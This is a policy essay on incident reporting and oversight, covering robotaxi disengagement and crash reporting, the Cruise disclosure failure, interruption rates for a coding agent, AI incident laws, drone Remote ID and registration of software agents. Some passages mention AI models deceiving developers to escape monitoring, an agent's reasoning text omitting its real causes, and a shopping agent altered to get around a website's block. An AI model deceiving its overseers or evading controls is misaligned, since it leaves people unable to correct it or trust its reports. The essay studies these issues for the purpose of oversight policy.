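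San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagements, but its *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025) called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than the old one. Suppose a test car's sensors and computers are working normally, but the software misjudges a cyclist's path and the driver brakes. The old rule required the company to report this because the takeover was needed for safety. Under the new rule, the company has to decide whether a bad prediction is a malfunction. It might reasonably say that the software worked as designed and the design was not good enough, which was also true of Uber's software in Tempe. The new form's list of causes includes weather and the actions of other road users, so the DMV may intend a broad reading, but its definition leaves unclear whether a bad prediction counts.

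The department can ask for more information about any incident on a public road, but it will struggle to ask about a takeover it hasn't been told about.

The rule for reporting hard braking leaves less to judgment. During testing, a company must report any event in which the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, a test that a computer can apply. However, the rule covers only roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, and SFMTA points out that San Francisco has almost none apart from its freeways. The streets where test cars meet the most pedestrians will therefore produce hardly any braking reports.

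The public record will no longer show when a driver took over because they thought the car was about to do something dangerous, unless the company also finds a system failure. The new figures also can't be compared with the old ones. If a company reports 200 disengagements in 2025 and 20 system failures in 2027, outsiders won't know how much of the fall came from better software. SFCTA's *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) proposed keeping disengagement rates instead and requiring companies to break down mileage by place, type of road and time of day. That would have dealt with the easy-motorway problem, but not with the differences in what companies counted. The final rules require more frequent mileage reports but not a breakdown by county or city, an omission SFMTA had objected to in the draft.

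### Takeovers of a coding agent

Users also take over from software agents, either by interrupting an agent while it works or by rejecting an action it proposes. The agent may also stop to ask the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for some of these in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval.

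New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the work. Users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, since they can refuse a bad step when the agent proposes it, while those who let the agent run have to stop it midway. A ranking that counted these interruptions as disengagements would instead show the agent getting worse as its users gained experience, which is less plausible.

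That may be right, but the figures do not prove it. About 91% of experienced users' turns went uninterrupted, and the interruption rate does not measure how many of those turns contained a mistake. Experienced users may also have supervised differently from the start. The study covered people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user.

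A turn is also a poor measure of exposure. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. If experienced users' turns were on average twice as long as beginners', interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than beginners made.

The reasons for interrupting were mixed too. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, the user stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5%, the user had changed the requirements. A single count of all these interruptions would have the same problem that car companies complained about.

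The closest thing to evidence of improvement comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the drop in interventions more informative, because inattention alone could reduce interventions but would not make more tasks succeed. However, the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figures cover all sessions, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

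Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action. The company sells the agent and would benefit from lighter rules, but others share its concern about frequent approval requests. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not produce safe behaviour.

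### What a fall in interruptions shows

Suppose the joinery workshop's bookkeeper reviews 1,000 payments that the invoice agent proposes and stops 30, then stops 16 of the next 1,000. The invented figures below show three ways this could happen.

| | Wrong payments proposed | Wrong payments stopped | Correct payments stopped | Total stopped | Wrong payments made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 30 | 4 |
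| Next 1,000, better agent | 5 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 1 |
| Next 1,000, greater trust | 20 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Next 1,000, less attention | 20 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 12 |

In the second case the agent is no better, but the bookkeeper has learned which payments don't need a query. This saves time and does no harm. In the third case the bookkeeper has started checking payments less carefully, and three times as many wrong payments go out as before. The workshop's log would show the same 16 stops in every case.

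To tell these cases apart, the log would also have to record:

- how many payments the agent handled of each kind, since a month of regular bills is easier than a month of new suppliers
- whether the bookkeeper, the agent or a fixed limit in the payment tool stopped the payment
- the reason, with corrections listed separately from changes of plan
- whether the bookkeeper was approving each payment or letting them through automatically
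- which version of the model and its instructions was running
- any wrong payment that came to light later, for example when a supplier complained

Even this log would omit mistakes that nobody noticed. The accounting-software firm could estimate how many there are by adding a few test invoices with known errors to the bookkeeper's queue and blocking the payment tool from paying them. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. If the bookkeeper stopped 18 of 20 planted errors in spring but only 9 of 20 in autumn, a drop in interruptions over the same months would be a warning that the bookkeeper was missing more errors.

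The accounting-software firm is also better placed than the AI company to keep the log. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code because it runs the product, but it has no reliable way to link the separate requests that other firms' agents send to its models. A rule that required only model developers to report interruption rates would miss most of the agents their customers build.

A public ranking of invoice agents by these counts would create the same incentives that spoiled the car reports. A firm could reduce escalations by building an agent that asks fewer questions, and reduce interruptions by showing the bookkeeper less of what the agent is doing. The counts would be more useful for tracking one agent over time. A sudden rise after an update would be a reason to examine the agent, and a sudden fall would be a reason to repeat the planted-error test.

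## Incident reporting

Disengagement reports depended on each company's view of which takeovers mattered. Crashes are less open to interpretation, so NHTSA built its main reporting rule for automated vehicles around them. Any such rule has to specify what triggers a report, who files it and how soon, what it must contain, and how much of it the public can read.

NHTSA first issued its rule, the Standing General Order, in June 2021. Until then, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency had few timely sources of information about these crashes, and the quality of those sources varied by manufacturer. The order requires reports only from the companies it names, not from car owners. As of May 2026, it named 106 companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of driving software.

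### What the order requires

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has applied since 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
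| A vehicle needs a tow | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide, its company may have to report the crash, because the order covers any vehicle that contributes, or allegedly contributes, to someone else's collision.

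The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash, meaning information from "any internal or external source". A customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story is enough, even if the company has not verified it. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

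The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association, wants to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, as in European rules. At 60 mph, a car travels half a mile in 30 seconds and 440 feet in five. Either window would cover a crash in which the software switches off just before impact. The longer one also covers a crash in which the driver switched the system off 20 seconds earlier, perhaps by accident, and still thinks the car is steering. NHTSA kept the 30-second window for this reason.

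### The cost of reporting, and near misses

Since the 2025 amendment, companies no longer have to file a first report within one day or send in empty monthly reports. They also don't have to report a crash that another company has already reported, unless they have different information about it. NHTSA's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) estimates that complying with the order now takes the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, and costs about $2.4 million. The estimate covers 9,574 reports and updates at about two hours each.

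Carmakers say the estimated reporting burden is far too low, because a company must look at every crash it hears about to find the ones it has to report. Under an older programme, manufacturers sent NHTSA about 18,000 claims and notices of death, injury and damage a year between 2018 and 2022. If screening each one took an hour, the burden would nearly double, but it would still cost about 30 cents for each new vehicle sold in the United States.

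NHTSA cited the reporting burden in refusing some additions. It will not require reports of near misses or of cases where the automation prevented a collision. It also defended the exemption for minor damage, because its experience with thousands of reports suggests that "fender benders" rarely give it anything to act on.

State licensing and registration officials disagree. AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) argues that a pattern of minor failures can be an early sign of a serious defect. But if another car rolls slowly into a robotaxi that failed to detect it, and the damage is $900, NHTSA gets no report. The association overstates the gap, because it reads the order as requiring a monthly report only when the damage exceeds $1,000 and the automated car was also the only vehicle involved or hit the other one, when either condition is enough.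 Its main point still stands, and the burden of reporting is a weak objection to it. California's hard-braking rule shows that a computer can detect some near misses from an exact definition, and reporting those would take much less of a lawyer's time than a crash report does.

The order does give NHTSA early warning. On 6 May 2026 the agency opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi developer operating in Texas, after reviewing crash footage and the company's own reports, according to Covington's blog Inside Global Tech (2026). In the crashes, the cars had trouble changing lanes, responding to vehicles ahead, or avoiding objects that partly blocked the lane. An official who saw only one of those crashes could not have known it was part of a pattern.

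### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

A robotaxi company usually learns of a crash within minutes because it operates the car and receives its data, while the maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may never find out about a crash.

Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that tests cars, cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when federal investigators called. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed that collection to send crash data. Because the reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of a crash, the company can report a death weeks after the crash without breaking the rule.

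Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies to look for crashes if they are technically able to detect them. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already includes every source of information. That doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can accept information from every source without looking for any. The rule also favours makers that collect little data. NHTSA acknowledges on its page about the order that a company with good data links may report more crashes than one with poor links simply because it learns of more of them.

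The carmakers want to solve the problem by dropping Level 2 from the order. They point out that drivers remain responsible at that level, that roughly half of new cars now offer such a system, and that owners can complain to NHTSA directly. NHTSA refused because Level 2 reports have contributed to numerous investigations. Owners may also not know whether the system was on, or may be too badly hurt to say.

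### Redacted narratives

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information. These are the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the company's narrative of what happened. Tesla, for instance, has claimed confidentiality for many of its crash narratives.

Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA answers that federal law prevents it from releasing information properly claimed as confidential, even to state governments, though it reviews the claims and may reject them. AAMVA asked NHTSA to add a field showing whether the car was inside its ODD, apparently unaware that the form already had one, perhaps because companies often withhold the answer.

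A narrative can contain real trade secrets, such as how the software classified an object, but it also contains facts that any bystander could have seen. NHTSA tells companies to bracket only the confidential words, but it relies on them to choose those words. It could instead split the narrative into an account of events on the road, which would always be public, and an account of what the software did, which a company could ask to withhold.

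### The Cruise crash

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi, and the Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car pulled over out of traffic, as Cruise had designed it to do in that case. It drove about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

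Cruise met with NHTSA, the California DMV and the state highway patrol the next day. By then more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to an investigation Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2024). The firm found that Cruise's staff had meant to play the full video rather than describe what it showed. A poor internet connection probably interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to the officials. The DMV said that it saw footage only up to the car's first stop, heard about the rest from another agency, and received the full recording ten days later.

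Cruise also left the dragging out of both written reports that the Standing General Order required at the time, one due within a day and the other within ten days.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It gave as reasons that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. The penalties for poor disclosure came later:

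- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, in a settlement of June 2024
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, in September 2024, along with a plan to improve its reporting
- a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, when Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation

These penalties add up to about $2.1 million, little for a company that was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. The suspension did far more damage to the company. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. So the reporting rule had force mainly because a regulator that doubted the company's account could also take its cars off the road.

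The officials found out because the crash was prominent and they could ask for a video. Nobody would investigate as closely most of the 5,425 crashes that NHTSA expects automated driving companies to report each year. In 2026, some commenters asked for independent verification of the reports. NHTSA refused, partly because verification would delay the reports, and said it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints. NHTSA could avoid the delay by requiring companies to attach the raw recording whenever someone goes to hospital.

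The case also shows that redacting a report's narrative can hide part of what happened. If a company filed a full and honest report of the same crash today and NHTSA withheld the narrative, the public would learn that a robotaxi had hit a pedestrian who went to hospital, but probably not that the car had then driven off with her underneath.

### What mileage adds

NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it did not design the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparison. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. In 2026 the agency declined to add a mileage requirement and said it could ask for the figure during an investigation.

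Without mileage, even one company's crash trend is hard to interpret. If its crashes rise from 200 to 300 a year while its mileage triples, its crash rate has halved. NHTSA also argued that changing the 30-second window would make it harder to compare trends with those under earlier versions of the order, but it needs mileage to follow those trends.

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage on its website, which lets researchers calculate crash rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers, uses that mileage and the crashes Waymo reported under the Standing General Order. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas. The researchers adjusted the human rates for where in each city Waymo drives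 and for injury crashes that people never report to the police.

Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, but that figure is based on very few crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 99%.

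The study counts crashes regardless of fault, so Waymo could not improve its results by blaming other drivers. But Waymo supplied the researchers and the mileage data. The study also raises the human crash rate to account for unreported injuries, and a smaller adjustment would narrow the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Those drivers include people who were drunk or in old cars without modern safety equipment, so the study does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car. The data end in January 2025 and exclude motorways. They cover 56.7 million miles, which is too few to compare death rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated that such a comparison would require 275 million miles even with no fatal crashes.

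Despite those limits, this is much better evidence than a crash count or a disengagement rate. The injury reductions are large enough that modest errors in the benchmark would not reverse them. Outsiders can also check the crash counts in the calculation, because the order requires Waymo to report crashes.

### Turning the order into a regulation

The current order runs for three years from 24 April 2025, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation. When an earlier version was due to expire in April 2026, Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* reported that the agency planned to publish a proposal that November. In May 2026 NHTSA still described the proposal as planned. The carmakers also want a formal rulemaking because, they argue, an order covering most new cars should not rest on the agency's decision alone.

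Congress could act first. The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, told a House subcommittee in January that a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would require less crash reporting than NHTSA does now and let manufacturers hide the details. A separate road-funding bill, which a House committee approved in May, would require incident reports from operators of commercial automated vehicles such as trucks.

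NHTSA might also collect mileage data through its planned rulemaking on driving tests for automated vehicles. According to the Office of Management and Budget's entry for that rulemaking, the agency will also choose metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes". It would probably need a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, to track those outcomes.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Much like the accident rule for cars, Part 107 requires drone pilots to report a flight within ten days if it causes serious injury, loss of consciousness, or costly property damage. Damage to the drone itself does not count, so a pilot does not have to report a crash in an empty field that destroys only the drone. The rule also does not cover near misses, such as a drone passing a few feet from a helicopter.

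Aviation collects reports of near misses through a separate, voluntary system. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

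The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Its staff read each one, sometimes call the reporter for details, and remove anything that identifies the person before adding the report to a public database. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it waives the penalty for a person who filed a report within ten days, as long as the violation was unintentional and the person has had no other in the past five years. The system has received more than two million reports.

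Because reporting is voluntary, the database can't be used to measure how often incidents happen, but it is useful for finding hazards that nobody had thought to count. NHTSA has refused to make near-miss reports compulsory, but a similar voluntary system could still collect them. It could let a test driver or remote assistant describe a near miss without naming their employer.

Protection for confidential reports would work less well if companies could claim it for themselves. A pilot who reports an honest mistake has limited control over the design of the aircraft or the airspace, but a company that ships faulty software controls its design and could use a confidential report to protect itself. The protection should therefore go to individuals, as it does in aviation.

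### Incident duties for AI developers

Three laws require, or will soon require, some AI companies to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to developers of the most powerful general models. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems used for purposes the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring.

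| Law | Events that trigger a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or altered model, or from loss of control over one; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises that risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Largely the same events | 72 hours |
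| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious harm to property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |

The European duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules it depends on, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A separate article already requires providers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

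If the joinery workshop's invoice agent paid $4,800 to a fraudster, none of these laws would require a report. Paying suppliers is not a high-risk use under the EU Act, and nobody would have been hurt. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Reaching that sum would take more than 208,000 losses of $4,800. Even then, the law covers only certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack or theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and misreading invoices is not one of them.

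The threshold for reporting a car crash is $1,000 of damage, a millionth of California's threshold for AI. The laws have different purposes, and a state emergency office should not receive a report of every bad invoice. But very little reporting is required for harms between those extremes. A fault that cost 3,000 small firms $5,000 each would do $15 million of damage and trigger none of the three reporting duties. NHTSA learns about driving systems largely from reports of crashes in which nobody died, and no authority receives equivalent reports about AI agents.

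SB 53 goes further than the car rules in one respect, because it requires developers to report some near misses. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable even if it has harmed no one. The developer must first discover the deception, so the rule has the same weakness as "notice" in the Standing General Order. The public will see little of what is reported, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

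### A crash report for the invoice agent

A reporting rule for payment agents would need a triggering event equivalent to a crash. The best candidate is a payment sent to the wrong payee, in the wrong amount, or for a bill already paid. Like a crash, it happens on a particular date, and people can often agree that it happened before they agree whose fault it was. A rule based on such payments would not cover everything that can go wrong.

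| Failure | Who is likely to notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a fraudster | The real supplier, still waiting for the money | Weeks later |
| Bill paid twice | The supplier, who may say nothing | At the year-end accounts, or never |
| Bill underpaid | The supplier | Within days |
| One supplier's prices sent to a rival | Possibly nobody | Possibly never |
| Forged invoice that the bookkeeper stops | The bookkeeper | At once |

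The forged invoice in the last row is a near miss, and it would be easy to report because the payment tool could record every payment that someone stops on suspicion of fraud.

The accounting-software firm should file the reports, because it has the logs and can compare them across customers. But the supplier will complain to the workshop, so the workshop needs a duty to pass the complaint on. Otherwise the firm, like Ford, would have data from its product but no news of the harm. The rule that only one company need report a crash would rarely help here, because the AI company knows which model was running, the accounting-software firm knows the agent's instructions, and the workshop knows what it had ordered.

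A 30-second window would make no sense for payments. Suppose the agent replaces a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's on 3 March, and the bookkeeper pays the next bill by hand on 28 March. The agent was idle when the money left, but it caused the loss. The rule should apply if the agent handled any step that led to the payment, however long before.

The main practical obstacle is the number of reports. If the accounting-software firm's customers send 200,000 payments a month and one in 1,000 is wrong, the firm would have 200 errors to report. At NHTSA's figure of two hours per report, that would take 400 hours a month. A rule modeled on the car rules could require the firm to report errors above $1,000, and any payment to an account outside the approved list, within five days, while it might still be able to trace the money. The firm could list the other errors in a monthly table with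 the number of payments handled, so that readers could calculate the error rate.

No US agency has the job of receiving such reports. Until one does, the firm could send them to its customers, who need to know whether other workshops have had the same problem.

### Do logs make up for the missing crash?

The biggest objection to modeling AI agent incident reports on crash reports is that much of the harm agents do leaves nothing visible. The strongest reply is that an agent's log can preserve more evidence than a crash site. It can record every email the agent opened, every figure it extracted and every instruction it sent to the bank, in order and timed to the second.

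A log does not show which of its entries were mistakes. To discover that an invoice was forged, for example, someone has to compare the log with the records of the supplier who supposedly sent it.

The accounting-software firm could do this by checking a random sample of payments with the suppliers. The firm could also use the sample to estimate how many errors go unreported. Suppose suppliers complain about 20 wrong payments in a quarter, and the firm finds 15 wrong payments in its sample, of which suppliers had complained about only five. Complaints therefore catch about a third of the errors, and the true total is closer to 60 than to 20. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it assumes that the check finds every error in the sample. Even so, it gives the regulator an idea of how much is missing from the reports, which the Standing General Order does not provide for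 Level 2 cars.

Logs also may not show why an error happened, even after someone has found it. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. The car had recorded a great deal, including that Brown's hands were off the wheel for 37 minutes of a 40-minute trip. According to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, investigators could tell from the data that the car had not detected the lorry, but not why. An AI agent's log may include the reasoning the model wrote as it worked, but that text can omit what actually led to the decision.

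Investigators could look for the cause by giving the same version of the agent the same forged invoice 100 times, then changing the sender's address or the layout to see which changes stop it from paying. They would need the exact model, instructions and documents from the day of the payment. A reporting rule would therefore have to require the AI company to keep the old model available for testing after moving its customers to a new one.

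## Registration and remote identification

Before anyone can investigate an agent or complain about it, they have to know whose agent it was. With cars, three kinds of information are involved. Registration is a record of who is responsible for a machine, such as the file a state keeps on a car's owner. Identification is a signal that links the machine to that record, such as a number plate. Tracking is a history of what the machine did, which a network of cameras can build by reading plates all day. Registration is of little use at the roadside without plates, but plates don't lead to tracking unless someone stores the sightings.

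### How Remote ID works

The FAA calls Remote ID a "digital license plate" for drones. It works in four steps:

1. The owner registers with the FAA and lists the drone's serial number.
2. In flight, the drone uses short-range radio, usually Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, to broadcast its serial number, position, height and speed, along with the position of its control station. A drone with built-in Remote ID may send a temporary session number instead of the serial number. A drone with an add-on module broadcasts its take-off point instead of the control station's position.
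3. Anyone in range with a suitable receiver, including many phones, can read the signal.
4. Only the FAA can match the number to the owner's name, which it can share with police and security agencies.

A neighbour can therefore find out where the pilot is standing but not who the pilot is. For a pilot who fears a confrontation, location may be more sensitive than identity.

The smallest recreational drones, up to 250 grams, need neither registration nor Remote ID. Other drones without Remote ID equipment may fly only within the operator's sight and inside an "FAA-Recognized Identification Area", as the law firm Wiley explains in *D.C. Circuit Upholds Drone Remote ID Rule*. Only schools, colleges and community-based organisations such as the Academy of Model Aeronautics can request such an area. Someone who sees a drone over a model-aircraft club's field knows to ask the club about it.

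### The privacy challenge

Tyler Brennan and his company RaceDayQuads, a drone equipment retailer, sued the FAA over its remote identification rule in March 2021. According to JURIST's *US federal appeals court upholds Federal Aviation Administration drone identification rule* (2022), his main argument was that the rule amounted to "constant, warrantless governmental surveillance" in breach of the Fourth Amendment. He also argued that the FAA had violated rulemaking procedures. Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., unanimously rejected both claims on 29 July 2022.

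The Fourth Amendment protects people only where they have a reasonable expectation of privacy. The court held that drone pilots generally have no such expectation about the location of their drone systems during flight. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Remote ID Ruling for FAA in RaceDayQuads Suit* (2022), the court also noted that the rule does not permit government bodies to store Remote ID data for later use. The rule also gives nobody access to the operator's non-public personal information, apart from one exception to which the usual legal protections apply.

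The court therefore approved the identification requirement but not its use for tracking. Mondaq's *FAA's Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Rule and Requirements Survives Constitutional Challenge* points out that the ruling still allows a pilot to sue over how the government uses the data in a particular case. That pilot might cite *Carpenter v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's phone location history. But the limit on storage applies to the government, so a private company could still set up receivers and keep every signal they pick up.

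### Police who could not read the plates

Pilots had to comply by 16 September 2023. Many could not buy an add-on module in time, so the FAA held off enforcement against them until 16 March 2024.

By then pilots were better prepared for Remote ID than the police were. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Drones* (2024) in June of that year. It found that the state, local and tribal police GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA had given police forces videos and websites about flying their own drones, but few resources on identifying other people's. Remote ID could help police because it broadcasts the operator's position. GAO's *Drones Take Flight, So Do Concerns About Safety* describes locating the operator as one of the biggest challenges police face with unauthorised drones.

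The FAA accepted GAO's recommendations, but progress was slow. In late 2024, when people were reporting mysterious drones over the north-eastern United States, Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool* found that local police still could not look up registration data themselves. The government had already made owners pay for their drones to broadcast a serial number, but an officer who read that number with a receiver had to ask the FAA whose drone it was.

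The signal's short range is another limit. Companies that want drones to share the sky need a network that shows where other drones are in real time. Some told GAO that the FAA's plans for this were unclear, according to Unmanned Airspace's *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace*.

### Who must be visible to whom

Remote ID lets people on the ground detect a drone but does little for pilots in the air, because their instruments aren't built to receive it. Crewed aircraft use a different system, ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position to controllers and other aircraft. US rules require it in the busiest airspace, but many older and recreational aircraft don't have it. Making aircraft detectable through such signals is called electronic conspicuity.

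Drones have always had to give way to crewed aircraft. The proposed Part 108 would reverse this in some cases for drones flying beyond their operator's sight, giving them what the FAA calls "presumptive right-of-way". The trade site DroneXL lists the exceptions. A crewed aircraft would keep its priority if it was:

- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or another approved device
- in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports
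- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- over one of the most densely populated areas

Under the proposed Part 108, an old two-seat plane without a transmitter, flying low over farmland, would have to give way to a delivery drone. More than half of the roughly 3,100 substantive comments on the proposal addressed this right-of-way rule. Groups representing private pilots, airline pilots and owners of experimental aircraft objected strongly.

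The FAA has a reasonable case, because a drone can avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position much more easily than one it has to detect with cameras or radar. Transmitters also help crewed aircraft avoid each other. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) sets a goal of moving away from an airspace that "accommodates the least equipped users".

But a duty to give way prevents a collision only if whoever has it can see the other aircraft. At 100 mph, a pilot who first spots a hovering drone from 1,000 feet away has less than seven seconds to avoid it. The proposal would change who is at fault without helping the pilot see the drone. Several aviation groups asked the FAA to require electronic conspicuity for all aircraft instead. This would also impose costs on people who were flying long before drones, but drones could then detect and avoid their aircraft. Ryan reports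 that GAO returned to the subject in 2026 and found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones. The FAA should close those gaps before it shifts the duty to pilots.

### Registering software agents

Suppose a software agent orders $9,000 of oak from a timber merchant and nobody pays. The merchant has a claim, but a court needs a named defendant and an address for the legal papers. Even if the user is responsible, the merchant may have dealt only with the agent and have no way to find the user.

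In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026), a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues for registration mainly because it can be hard to find who is responsible for an agent. Companies posed a similar problem, which states solved with registration. A company must name someone to accept legal papers on its behalf, so a creditor doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield argues that highly autonomous agents will also need public, durable and traceable identification. If lawmakers decide that a user or developer should answer for an agent, they will have to require a public record linking the agent to that user or developer. A public registry is needed because private registries can settle matters among their own members but don't cover strangers harmed by an agent.

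Hadfield would also make anyone who deals with an agent responsible for checking that it is registered. Businesses could face penalties for dealing with an unregistered agent, as employers already do if they fail to check that a new employee may legally work. The state would then not have to find every unregistered agent itself. It could also withdraw the registration of an agent that broke the rules, which would quickly make it commercially worthless.

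Hadfield thinks that agents may eventually become legal persons that own property and can be sued in their own names. The case for registration does not depend on this. But company registers also show that a name is not enough, since a registered company may have no assets. She accepts that any agent made a legal person would need assets or insurance.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose a more detailed kind of identification, with a separate ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with that instance could look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact to shut it down. Hadfield's register would mainly help after a dispute had begun, but these IDs could also help someone decide whether to deal with the agent. Chan and colleagues consider IDs most worthwhile where AI systems make payments or contact people,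 and the joinery workshop's invoice agent does both.

### Amazon and the undeclared shopper

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity shows why an agent's maker might not want the agent identified. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Browsers send websites a short line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the software making the request. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon says in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that got around it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

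Amazon sued Perplexity that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order within days and threw it out on 4 August.

The appeals court's decision depended on how the assistant works. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers and that the assistant was a tool. This reasoning may not protect an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts an online store from there. The judges also noted that Amazon could still restrict access through its terms of service.

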